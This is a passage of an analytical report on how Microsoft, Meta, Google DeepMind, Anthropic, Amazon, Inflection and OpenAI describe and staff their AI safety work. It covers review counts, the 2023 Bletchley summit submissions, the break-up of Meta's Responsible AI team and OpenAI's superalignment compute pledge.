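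The Center also wrote that "a large portion of the team" did basic quality control. Its examples included a prototype Excel add-in that helped users assess code written by AI, and research on when programmers find code suggestions most helpful. It considered this work closer to market research than to safety research. That seems right for the second example but is less clear for the first, because a tool that helps people notice faulty code could prevent harm. A list of research projects does not show how many people worked on each, so the "large portion" is also a guess.

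For the third argument, the Center searched the 40-page report for words such as "catastrophe", "weapon", "danger" and "nuclear", and found none. "Hack" appeared once, in a reference to a hackathon. A word search is easy to repeat but crude, since a company can discuss a serious risk in bland language. Still, the result suggests that extreme risks were not a priority in the report. The Center asked Microsoft to explain who was working on them.

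Microsoft has since written more about such risks. In 2025 it described its new Frontier Governance Framework, which covers models that could threaten national security or public safety. In the 2026 report, Microsoft discusses the loss of human control over AI and mentions eight outside firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It does not say how many of its own employees work on these risks.

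### The reports of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft stopped publishing a total count of its responsible AI staff after 2024. The main text of the 2025 report doesn't give one, and neither do the 2026 report's pages on people and governance or its chapters on products, research and training.

Both reports instead describe how responsible AI work is organized. A Responsible AI Council sits at the top and meets quarterly under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, each accountable for whether their part of the company follows the rules. Leaders in each division run the process for them. Below these leaders, employees called "champions" help colleagues in their product groups apply the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. Microsoft calls this network its Responsible AI Governance Community, and a committee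 of the board of directors follows its progress.

This arrangement makes it fairly clear who is responsible for what, which a headcount does not. Scott, who helps lead the council, was one of the two executives Montgomery had described in 2022 as pressing to ship products. His influence over products puts him in a good position to delay one, but he also has strong reasons not to. Neither report gives an example of the council delaying a product.

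In 2025 Microsoft used "Responsible AI community" to mean its governance network plus several other groups, including its AI Red Team and Microsoft Research. In 2026 it wrote that some members of the community build custom AI systems for customers, and that these members submitted about 30 per cent of the cases in its review of sensitive uses. A single headcount of the community is therefore harder to interpret, because it would combine people who review products with people whose products they review.

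Microsoft still counts people in other ways. In the 2025 report it gave these figures for training and events:

- 99 per cent of employees had completed a course on business conduct that included responsible AI.
- Seven learning sessions on responsible AI had 6,798 attendees in total.
- A separate event had 1,020 people at its live session.
- Employees entered 738 AI projects with a responsible AI element in the company's annual hackathon.

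The 6,798 attendances could represent far fewer people, because someone who went to all seven sessions would count seven times. An average session had about 970 people. In 2026 Microsoft added that more than 3,000 engineers had attended workshops on the risks of AI agents, and that over 80 employees from more than 30 teams had helped to rewrite the Standard. These figures show that many employees learned something about responsible AI, but not how many had time set aside to practise it.

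The 2026 report does contain a staff total for one workplace, in a passage about jobs for local residents. A data centre in Quincy, Washington, employs about 400 people, and Microsoft expected that number to reach 700 by the end of the year.

Microsoft has not explained why it dropped the responsible AI total. It may have decided, reasonably, that the number meant little once the work was spread across so many divisions. The total may also have fallen, or Microsoft may have tired of critics comparing it with the size of the AI workforce. The little evidence available suggests a larger community, since in 2025 Microsoft described "a wider network of employees" who helped teams prepare for reviews. But the number of full-time specialists could still have fallen, and the 2024 report was the last to give a figure for them.

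### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft used to publish counts of its responsible AI staff but now publishes counts of reviews. It conducts two main kinds of review before releasing a product, one for generative AI and one for sensitive uses.

A sensitive use is one that could do serious harm to someone's life or rights. Employees must report a system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three tests:

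- It could have a major effect on a person's legal status or opportunities in life, as when software decides who gets priority for healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras in public places might discourage people from protesting.

A central team then works with the product's developers. Its members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science, and they can consult a panel of other experts in the company. The team looks for risks, arranges tests and sets requirements, which often go beyond the general rules in the Standard.

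In the 2025 report, Microsoft gave the example of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. Reviewers saw a risk that the tool would mention a medical finding that was not in the radiologist's report. To meet their requirements, the developers left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed until a radiologist approved them. More than 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports before its wider release. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts without changes.

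In another case, reviewers and developers worried that the voice version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant could imitate a real person. The developers added a check that blocks any speech that differs too much from the available voices. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through the same kind of review in 2026. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission.

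These examples are better evidence of the reviewers' influence than any total, because they show what changed. But Microsoft chose them, and every product case study in the two reports is about something it released. Google's early reports listed products that it had refused to sell. Microsoft has a list of restricted uses that employees may not pursue, which it extended to cover practices banned by the European Union's AI Act, such as social scoring. It has not disclosed how often anyone proposed such a use.

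### What the review counts leave out

The next table shows what Microsoft counted in its last two reports.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive-use cases | No total; 77 per cent involved generative AI | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |
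| Responsible AI staff | No total | No total |

All three kinds of work grew. Microsoft has handled over 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, so it handled about 1,450 before July 2025, or roughly 240 a year. It handled nearly twice as many in the latest year. The number of generative AI cases also almost doubled, although neither report covers cases from the first half of 2025. Adding the two kinds of case together could count a product such as Copilot Cowork twice.

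It is unclear what a generative AI "case" involved. In different places, Microsoft's 2026 report describes the 2,500 as cases submitted for expert guidance, releases that the company assessed and reviews that it conducted. A submitted case might end in a thorough review, a quick approval or a withdrawal. Microsoft also changed the process during the period, so employees now answer a few factual questions about their product and software directs them to the rules that apply.

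This could be a sensible use of the reviewers' time, because a small update to a writing tool needs less attention than an agent that handles patients' records. Using software to sort the easy cases leaves more hours for the hard ones. But an employee might give a wrong answer, and a dangerous product would then get only a light review. Microsoft added quality checks to prevent this but did not report how often they found a mistake.

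The most important omission is the number of reviewers. Suppose each sensitive-use case has one reviewer and a year has 250 working days. With 45 reviewers, each would handle ten cases a year and could spend five weeks on each case. With five reviewers, each would handle 90 cases and have less than three days per case. Microsoft would report "more than 450 reviews" either way. The growth in cases is also hard to interpret without the number of reviewers. If that number stayed the same while the cases doubled, each case got half as much reviewer time, though better tools could have made up the difference.

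The counts also leave out the results of reviews. Microsoft does not report how many products its reviewers refused, how many launches they delayed, or how many ideas teams dropped after early objections. A low number of refusals would not prove much, since the champions may fix or discourage bad proposals before a reviewer sees them. Delays would be a more useful measure, since a company that never postpones a launch because of a review probably doesn't let reviewers ask for major changes.

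The reports also do not show how many products should have been reviewed but were not. Microsoft may well know, because in September 2024 it gave its internal teams a dashboard that tracks which parts of the company use its responsible AI workflow tool and whether they have completed the requirements.

Microsoft already publishes results of this kind for problems reported after release. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about its AI products, and more than 600 of them became full safety or security cases. According to the 2026 report, 28 per cent of those cases turned out to involve no vulnerability, 21 per cent involved leaked information and 13 per cent involved harm caused by AI. Microsoft warns that the data is noisy and the percentages are approximate. Readers would learn more about the reviewers' power from a similar breakdown of how many of the 450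 sensitive-use cases were approved, changed, delayed, withdrawn or refused than from another headcount.

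## The safety policies written for the 2023 Bletchley summit

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government set the questions, whereas Google and Microsoft choose the topics of their yearly reports. The answers show what several companies told the government about their safety staff at about the same time. The companies wrote a lot about tests and reviews, made a few claims about who could delay a product, and said almost nothing about how many people did the work.

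### What the government asked

The request covered nine areas:

1. Responsible capability scaling, or how a company manages risk as its models become more powerful
2. Model evaluations and red teaming
3. Sharing information about models with governments, users and others
4. Security, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model)
5. Ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
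6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks
7. Research on the risks of AI
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse
9. Controls and audits of training data

The UK government published the answers on 27 October. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection joined late, with a policy dated 30 October. A ministerial statement of 9 November on the website Parallel Parliament (2023) lists all seven companies.

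Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the government's questions. Officials did not ask how many people work on safety, what they cost or what a safety team may decide, though a few questions came close. The question on capability scaling covers when a company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model, but not who would make that judgement. The question on research covers "any efforts" to understand AI's risks, including free computing power for outside researchers, but not amounts. In the questions on vulnerabilities and misuse, officials requested response times, which depend partly on staffing. Amazon replied that it was committed to investigating reports quickly, but gave no times.

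On the same day as the companies' answers, the UK government published a companion paper listing possible practices for each area. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that a company's board might approve its scaling policy and that named individuals might be accountable for key decisions. It also suggested telling governments which teams and individuals take part at each stage of risk management, and how much time and how many resources went into evaluating a model.

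A company that followed these suggestions would have described its safety staff fairly well. But the companies had probably written their answers before the paper came out. Anthropic had already sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The ministerial statement describes the company policies as a response to the paper, which seems to get the order wrong unless officials had shared a draft.

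### Who could stop a release

Inflection, a start-up building a "personal AI" to act as a companion and assistant, made the strongest claim about its safety staff. Its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) describes an in-house safety team that reviewed models before launch. Models that failed the company's internal standards could not launch. The team was "not beholden to a product or technical team" and could delay a launch or scrap a feature even when the decision was unpopular. A single launch over the team's objection would have disproved this, but Inflection did not name the team's leader, explain who could overrule the team or give an example of a launch it had delayed.

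The same team monitored the platform for misuse around the clock and could block malicious users. If one person was always on duty, monitoring would have required at least five people working 40 hours a week, plus time to review new models. Fewer people could have done it if automatic alarms covered the nights and staff were only on call.

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes more groups, but with weaker stated powers. A Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with researchers to identify which proposed models posed risks, and assessed those models. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders, then made "recommendations about whether to proceed" with a model and on what conditions. The council had met regularly for more than five years. Google also had a company-wide Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives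 and handled new and high-risk issues.

Google DeepMind did not say who received the senior leaders' recommendations or whether anyone had ever rejected one, though in practice such a recommendation may work like an order. The company's clearest checkpoint was for training data. Researchers who wanted to use a dataset had to apply to a dedicated data team, which started a review by legal, ethics and security staff, among others.

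Microsoft had the most elaborate structure. Since 2021 it had run a Deployment Safety Board jointly with OpenAI. The board reviewed any model that crossed a capability threshold set by the two companies, before the model was first released or used in further products. It had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did a separate safety review of each product built on the model. It also listed its Responsible AI Council, its Office of Responsible AI, the "champs" in its product groups and an AI Red Team that was independent of those groups.

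Microsoft did not claim that any of these bodies could block a release. It wrote that its governance let it "convene leadership to make tough calls", which suggests that hard cases went to executives. Readers also needed to know what happened if Microsoft wanted to release a model and OpenAI's members on the joint board objected, or the other way round.

Amazon's firmest commitment was about security. Its cloud division, AWS, tested new products, and staff had to deal with every significant security risk they found before a product could launch. Amazon stated no equivalent rule for other harms, such as biased or dangerous answers. The AWS Trust & Safety team mostly investigated reports of abuse after launch, but its specialists also advised product testers.

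Anthropic described pausing or delaying models as a commitment by the company, not as a power held by its safety staff. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* cited the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by catastrophic risk, with stricter safety measures required at each higher level. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to take those measures, it would pause the training of more powerful models, delay their release, or both.

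This was the only promise among the five to stop training a model as well as releasing it. But Anthropic did not say in that answer which person or team would order the pause. *Responsible Scaling*, the policy institute IAPS's comparison of the policy with the UK guidance, recommended that Anthropic define risk thresholds that others could verify. A vague threshold leaves a lot of discretion to the person who decides whether a model has crossed it, so it matters who that person is.

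The table summarises the main groups at each company and what they could do.

| Company | Safety teams and bodies | Stated power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS Trust & Safety; security testers; red teams | Significant security risks block a launch |
| Anthropic | Team enforcing its rules for users | The company promises to pause training or delay release |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council; Responsible Development and Innovation team; Google's Responsible AI Council | The safety council recommends whether to proceed |
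| Inflection | In-house safety team | The team can delay a launch, and failed tests bar a model |
| Microsoft | Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI; Responsible AI Council; Office of Responsible AI; AI Red Team | The joint board reviews powerful models, with no stated veto |
| Meta | Responsible AI team, which it broke up in November 2023 | Scaling policy not yet published |
| OpenAI | New team to lead work on its scaling policy | Scaling policy not yet published |

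### The numbers they gave

Amazon, Google DeepMind, Inflection and Microsoft did not give the size of their safety staff. Google DeepMind came closest, writing that it had "a number of teams" working full-time on research into the ethics, safety and governance of AI. This separates full-time from part-time work but doesn't show how many people were on the teams. Amazon wrote that it had thousands of engineers working on machine learning and "a large number" of qualified security testers. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* described a team dedicated to enforcing the company's usage rules and said the company was "scaling our team".

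Microsoft's omission is the most informative because the company had published a headcount in May 2023, five months before it left the figure out of its answer to the UK government. *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), the blog post that summarised the answer, mentions only that the AI Red Team had gained new members. Microsoft can't have considered the total secret. It more likely answered only what it was asked, which suggests that a government has to ask for staff figures if it wants them.

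The companies were much more precise about money for people outside the company:

- Amazon and the US National Science Foundation had jointly put $20 million into a three-year programme of fairness research. It had supported 70 academics and led to 283 publications.
- Google had announced a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities that study responsible AI.
- Microsoft had chosen 125 research projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries for grants.

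Outsiders can check these resource claims by asking the recipients, but the claims don't show how much a company spends on its own safety staff. Some of the grants also had wider aims than safety, including Microsoft's, which partly supported scientific discovery. OpenAI had made a bigger promise about internal resources that July, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

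### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

Within days, a group of 15 researchers compared the answers with the 42 practices in the government's companion paper. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published their results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. A company received two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. The group did not score Inflection.

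| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82 per cent | Training data; it seemed to think the question was about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75 per cent | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Microsoft | 75 per cent | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74 per cent | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58 per cent | Little on sharing information with governments or outside audits |
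| Meta | 48 per cent | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

The researchers wrote that no company met more than 82 per cent of the practices, but this is too generous because the scores include points for "maybe". Anthropic's 82 per cent is about 69 points, which it could have earned by clearly meeting only 27 practices (64 per cent of the list) and possibly meeting the other 15. A company whose answers were vague on every practice could score 50 per cent, more than Meta did. The gap between OpenAI and the two companies just above it is about one point, so the order of those three means very little.

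Officials called their list a "potential menu" and acknowledged in their press release that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI, but the researchers treated the list as best practice that companies should be following. If the companies hadn't seen the list, some may have lost points for leaving out things that nobody had asked them about. The review was quick, as its title makes clear, and may contain mistakes. For instance, the researchers faulted Amazon for not mentioning model cards, but Amazon had described its AI Service Cards, which do a similar job.

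The researchers scored what companies wrote about their policies. They did not inspect the companies, interview staff or check whether anyone followed the policies, so a company that ignored its policies could still have scored well.

Staffing barely affected the result. The listed practice closest to staffing was a commitment to internal accountability and governance, which was worth two points out of 84. All six companies met another practice, to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested might be too broad. A company would meet it whether it had one safety researcher or a thousand.

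### What Nate Soares found missing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, applied a much higher standard. He thought most of the government's nine requests were reasonable but that none of the six original answers came close to adequate. He believed companies should stop work towards smarter-than-human AI altogether, so in his view even a well-run scaling policy would let them take unacceptable risks. He still considered some answers much better than others, ranking them from best to worst as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

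Soares thought the most obvious omission was independent assessment of risk. Soares proposed that a panel of actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers, judge how dangerous each company's work was and whether it should continue. The government had also not asked what would happen if tests showed that a model was dangerous, nobody could fix it, and smaller groups were close to building the same thing. Soares wanted governments to plan for that and to limit the computing power that companies could use to train models.

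The proposal for independent assessors matters for staffing claims because outsiders would rely less on a company's description of itself. Soares argued that a company's conduct mattered more than its written answers about policies or the expertise of its red team. Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for Soares, found little to evaluate unless a company argued with the question or wrote something plainly foolish. One company might offer outsiders up to $15,000 for finding a flaw and another $20,000, but that difference was little help in judging which was safer.

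Soares, Gray and the Leverhulme group all put Anthropic at or near the top and Amazon and Meta at the bottom. They all read the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources. A company that described itself inaccurately could have misled all of them in the same way.

The essay *On the UK Summit* was more positive, calling the publication of the policies "an excellent development" because people could now compare the companies and push for improvements. The point is fair, because once Inflection had written that its safety team could delay a launch, a former employee or a journalist could check that specific claim.

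### What became of the teams

In its answer, Google DeepMind mentioned a central team at Google that carried out ethical reviews before launch. This was almost certainly Responsible Innovation, which Google split up about three months later, in January 2024. Google DeepMind also wrote that Google was integrating checks on new models into its trust and safety and risk management systems. This hinted at the split, but British officials would have had little reason to take it as a warning.

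Google DeepMind's safety council lasted longer, and in December 2025 the company still listed it as the group that monitors new risks and reviews safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the council's two chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The company also published the scaling policy it had lacked in 2023, under the name Frontier Safety Framework. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported an updated version in February 2025.

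In 2023 Google DeepMind referred to "a number of teams" studying the risks of advanced systems, without naming them. A year later, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described theirs as the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk, with one part for alignment research and another for frontier safety. This description gives readers details they can track from year to year, which the 2023 wording did not.

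Microsoft kept its AI Red Team and its Responsible AI Council, which the same two executives still lead. Amazon kept its AWS Trust & Safety team and named it again in a report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Amazon also wrote a policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, under which "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one of the policy's thresholds. That team will usually know best how to do this, but it also has the most to lose from a delay, so someone else needs to check the safeguards.

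Anthropic's Safeguards team now handles enforcement as part of a wider role. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team of specialists in policy, engineering, threat intelligence and other fields who influence how the company trains its models as well as how it polices users. Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, who understood the original pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control.

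Anthropic still cites the policy when critics question its conduct. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, a spokesperson again pointed to the policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The policy has kept its name since 2023, so readers who remember the original promise could easily assume that the promise still applies.

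Inflection changed the most. In March 2024, five months after Inflection described its independent safety team, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection continued as a company, but its policy did not bind Microsoft, so a safety reviewer who moved there would have had only the authority Microsoft gave them. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but it is one of the signatories for which Stelling and colleagues found no published framework.

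## Meta's Responsible AI team

In October 2023 Meta told the UK government that it was continuing to invest in its Responsible AI team. It broke up the team about four weeks later, a shorter gap than at Google or Inflection.

### What Meta told the UK government

In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which the policy database AGORA dates to 20 October, Meta wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which supported work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

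The sentence appears in Meta's answer on responsible capability scaling, the question about more powerful models. A team that specialises in fairness and privacy may know little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. So even when the team existed, officials couldn't learn from the sentence who at Meta would decide that a model was too dangerous.

Meta also credited several other groups with safety work:

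- Its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, had spent a decade "working to develop safer AI systems".
- Employees, contract workers and outside vendors had red-teamed Llama 2, the language model Meta released in July 2023.
- More than 2,500 hackers had tested models from Meta and other companies at the DEF CON convention in August.
- Meta had put every dataset used to train Llama 2 through its standard privacy review.
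- Human reviewers would check the chatbot answers that users reported as harmful.
- Two councils of independent experts advised on the safety of young people.

Meta did not state the size, budget or authority of any of its own teams. The largest groups in the document are the outside hackers and "thousands of open source contributors" who, Meta argued, help find risks in openly released models. When the government asked how Meta monitored misuse after release, Meta answered only "See response above". That earlier response mostly lists ways for users and researchers to report problems, so officials learned almost nothing about who at Meta looked for unreported misuse.

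Five days after the date of the submission, Meta answered a letter from Senator Ed Markey about chatbots and teenagers. Markey had not asked about staff, and Meta's reply describes red teaming, filters and parental controls but does not name a safety team. The break-up of the Responsible AI team therefore did not make any of the reply out of date.

### A team that had already shrunk

The Responsible AI team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and had fallen to an estimated 25 by early October 2023. These figures come from Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* (Pattnaik, 2023), a summary of a report by the news site Insider. Benzinga produced the summary partly with AI tools, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The decline is more certain, because TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* also reports that Meta had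 laid off some members earlier in 2023.

Meta had also moved the team within the company. Until June 2022 it belonged to a central AI organisation under Jerome Pesenti, a vice president. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, then announced in Meta's *Building with AI across all of Meta* (2022) that product groups would take over most of the AI systems. Responsible AI moved to a team called Social Impact, and Pesenti left the company. Bosworth required the product groups to keep investing in both existing systems and new AI, but announced no similar condition for responsible AI.

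More staff cuts followed, and the work shifted towards legal compliance. One employee described the new purpose to Insider as "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti considered the change reasonable. It had some merit, because a product manager can ignore an ethicist's advice more easily than a legal requirement, but a compliance team has less reason to object to a harmful product that is legal. The Verge, which also summarised Insider's report that November, added that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could implement its ideas.

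The team's most visible work was a set of more than 20 system cards, which explain to the public how Facebook and Instagram recommend content. In the submission, Meta cited its "existing set of 22 system cards" as evidence of transparency. These are almost certainly the same cards, though Meta did not connect them with the team.

Meta had disbanded a similar group, its Responsible Innovation team (no relation to Google's team of that name), in September 2022, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). About two dozen people had worked there, and a vice president had publicly praised the team a year earlier. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims.

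### From submission to break-up

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 October | Benzinga summarises Insider's report that the team has shrunk to about 25 |
| 20 October | Date of Meta's submission, according to AGORA |
| 25 October | Meta replies to Senator Markey |
| 27 October | The UK government publishes the companies' answers |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |
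| 18 November | Meta confirms that it is dispersing the team |

The gap was 29 days from the date of the submission and 22 days from its publication.

The news site The Information first reported the team's break-up, based on an internal post. Most of the team moved to the generative AI unit and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Meta told Reuters that it wanted to bring these employees closer to the development of its main products. It said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company and that the change would let it "better scale to meet our future needs" (Reuters, *Moves members of its Responsible AI team*, 2023).

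Meta's wording changed slightly between the two statements. In October, Meta said it continued to invest in "our Responsible AI Team". In November, it said it continued to "prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development". Evidence that the team had closed would disprove the October statement, but the November statement would be very hard to disprove because almost any spending on the subject would make it true.

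### Was the statement misleading?

The phrase "continue to invest" was arguably misleading even without considering the break-up. By 20 October the team had lost more than a third of its members, if Insider's figures are right. The phrase is literally true as long as the team is still being paid, but most readers would take it to mean steady or growing support. An official who had read the submission but not Insider's report would not have known about the losses.

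Whether Meta also misled the government about the team's future depends on when managers decided to disperse it. Four weeks is a short time to plan new jobs for 25 people across two large units, so it is plausible that somebody was already discussing the change on 20 October. But companies sometimes reorganise small teams in a week or two, and the policy staff who usually write such documents may not have known about any plan. The internal post that The Information saw, earlier drafts of the reorganisation, or the list of people who approved the submission could settle this, but none of them is public.

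If managers made the decision in November, the sentence was correct about the team's existence when Meta wrote it and later became outdated. The UK government had asked for a one-time description and had no procedure for corrections. A copy that AGORA collected in September 2024, ten months after the break-up, still had the sentence in the present tense. Leaving an old submission unaltered is normal, but a reader who found it then could easily have concluded that the team still existed.

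Meta said the work continued without the team. This is possible, and Microsoft had made much the same argument about its product teams. Reports of the November change mention reassignments but no dismissals, and the team may also have had little independence by then. Testing Meta's account would require knowing what the 25 people were doing six months later, including how much of their time still went to responsible AI, who set their priorities, and whether anyone took over projects such as the system cards. Meta has published none of this. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that Meta split its AI organisation in May 2025 into a products team and a group called AGI Foundations, without job cuts. The split made this information harder to find because outsiders no longer had a team name to follow.

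The evidence suggests that the sentence gave a false impression of how the team had been doing, but that some of the work probably continued after the team was gone. Nobody outside Meta can say whether the company knew in October what it would do in November.

### Automated risk reviews

In 2025 Meta also changed its privacy review, which it had described in its submission to the UK government as "a central part" of how it develops products. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, which cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or violent content. Human reviewers had previously done nearly all of them, and a product update could not launch without their approval. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, with a list of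 requirements to meet before launch.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complicated problems, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be accurate if most decisions in a sensitive area are minor, such as changing the colour of a button on a teenager's account. As at Microsoft, the software depends on answers from the product teams, who want to launch. Meta could answer this objection by publishing the share of reviews it automates in each area and how often its audits reversed a decision.

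Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk review organisation in October 2025, according to The New York Times. That was about four times the final size of the Responsible AI team. Managers told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work, and the company said the change reflected the maturity of its programme. Because Meta was eliminating these jobs rather than moving them as it had in 2023, it could not say that the same people would continue the work elsewhere. It argued instead that the software would do the work as well or better, but outsiders have no data to check this.

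### Who decides under the Frontier AI Framework

Meta had described a more deliberate process for its most powerful models three months before NPR's report. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which it wrote to meet its Seoul commitments, has three stages of governance:

1. In planning, staff compare the intended model with existing ones and hold workshops on how someone could use it to cause a catastrophe.
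2. During development, they test the model, record its risks and add safeguards.
3. Before release, research or product teams assess the remaining risk, with a multidisciplinary group of reviewers "as needed". A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires changes or approves the model.

Under the framework, Meta will stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk. If a model would significantly help such an attack, Meta won't release it until it has reduced the risk. These limits are stronger than anything in the 2023 submission, which did not say when Meta would stop.

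The description of the people is much weaker. The governance section does not name a safety team, identify the members of the leadership team, or explain what happens if reviewers disagree with the leadership team. Its examples of experts who might take part in a risk assessment come from engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, legal and policy. Safety researchers may well be among the engineers, but Meta does not guarantee them a place. Senior decision-makers also approve the final judgement on how much a model would help an attacker, and Meta concedes that testing can't yet measure this definitively. The leaders who want to release a model may therefore have a lot of discretion over which limit applies to it.

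The automated product reviews and the framework cover different risks, so they do not contradict each other. The framework covers catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, while the reviews cover privacy and most everyday harms to users. The old Responsible AI team had worked on privacy and fairness, so its subjects fell mostly outside the framework's process, in which Meta promised to involve senior people throughout.

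### Changes in 2026

In April 2026, Meta issued a successor to the framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new framework adds loss of control over AI to the catastrophic risks that Meta considers. Meta also announced a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model.

In June 2026, Meta hired safety staff from Virtue AI, a start-up that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that the company was parting with them by early October. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Stone added that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

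A clash of work styles is a believable reason for a group hire to fail, and the departures alone don't mean that Meta cares less about safety. But they show how quickly a staffing figure can become outdated, since a count of Meta's safety staff in July 2026 could have included the Virtue employees.

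## OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power

Meta told the UK government that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team, but didn't say how much. OpenAI gave a figure in July 2023, when it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had at that point to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company restated the promise three times over the next 13 months. The last version covered much more work and no longer included a deadline or the date used to measure the computing power.

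### The July 2023 announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the Superalignment team. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to control one. Its existing methods relied on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise a model much smarter than they are.

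The team needed a lot of computing power, or "compute", because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem.

OpenAI described the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it wrote that it was starting the team "and dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most readers would conclude that the team was getting the compute. Further down, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. This wording pledged the compute to work on the problem, and the Superalignment team was only the main group doing that work.

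OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. A reader in 2023 would therefore not have expected those efforts to count towards the 20 per cent.

### A fifth of what?

The promise covered compute that OpenAI had "secured to date", so the amount would not grow with the company. If a company with 100 units of compute a year makes such a promise and sets aside 20, those 20 units will be 2 per cent of its compute when its total reaches 1,000. Someone who remembers only "20 per cent for safety" would expect 200 units.

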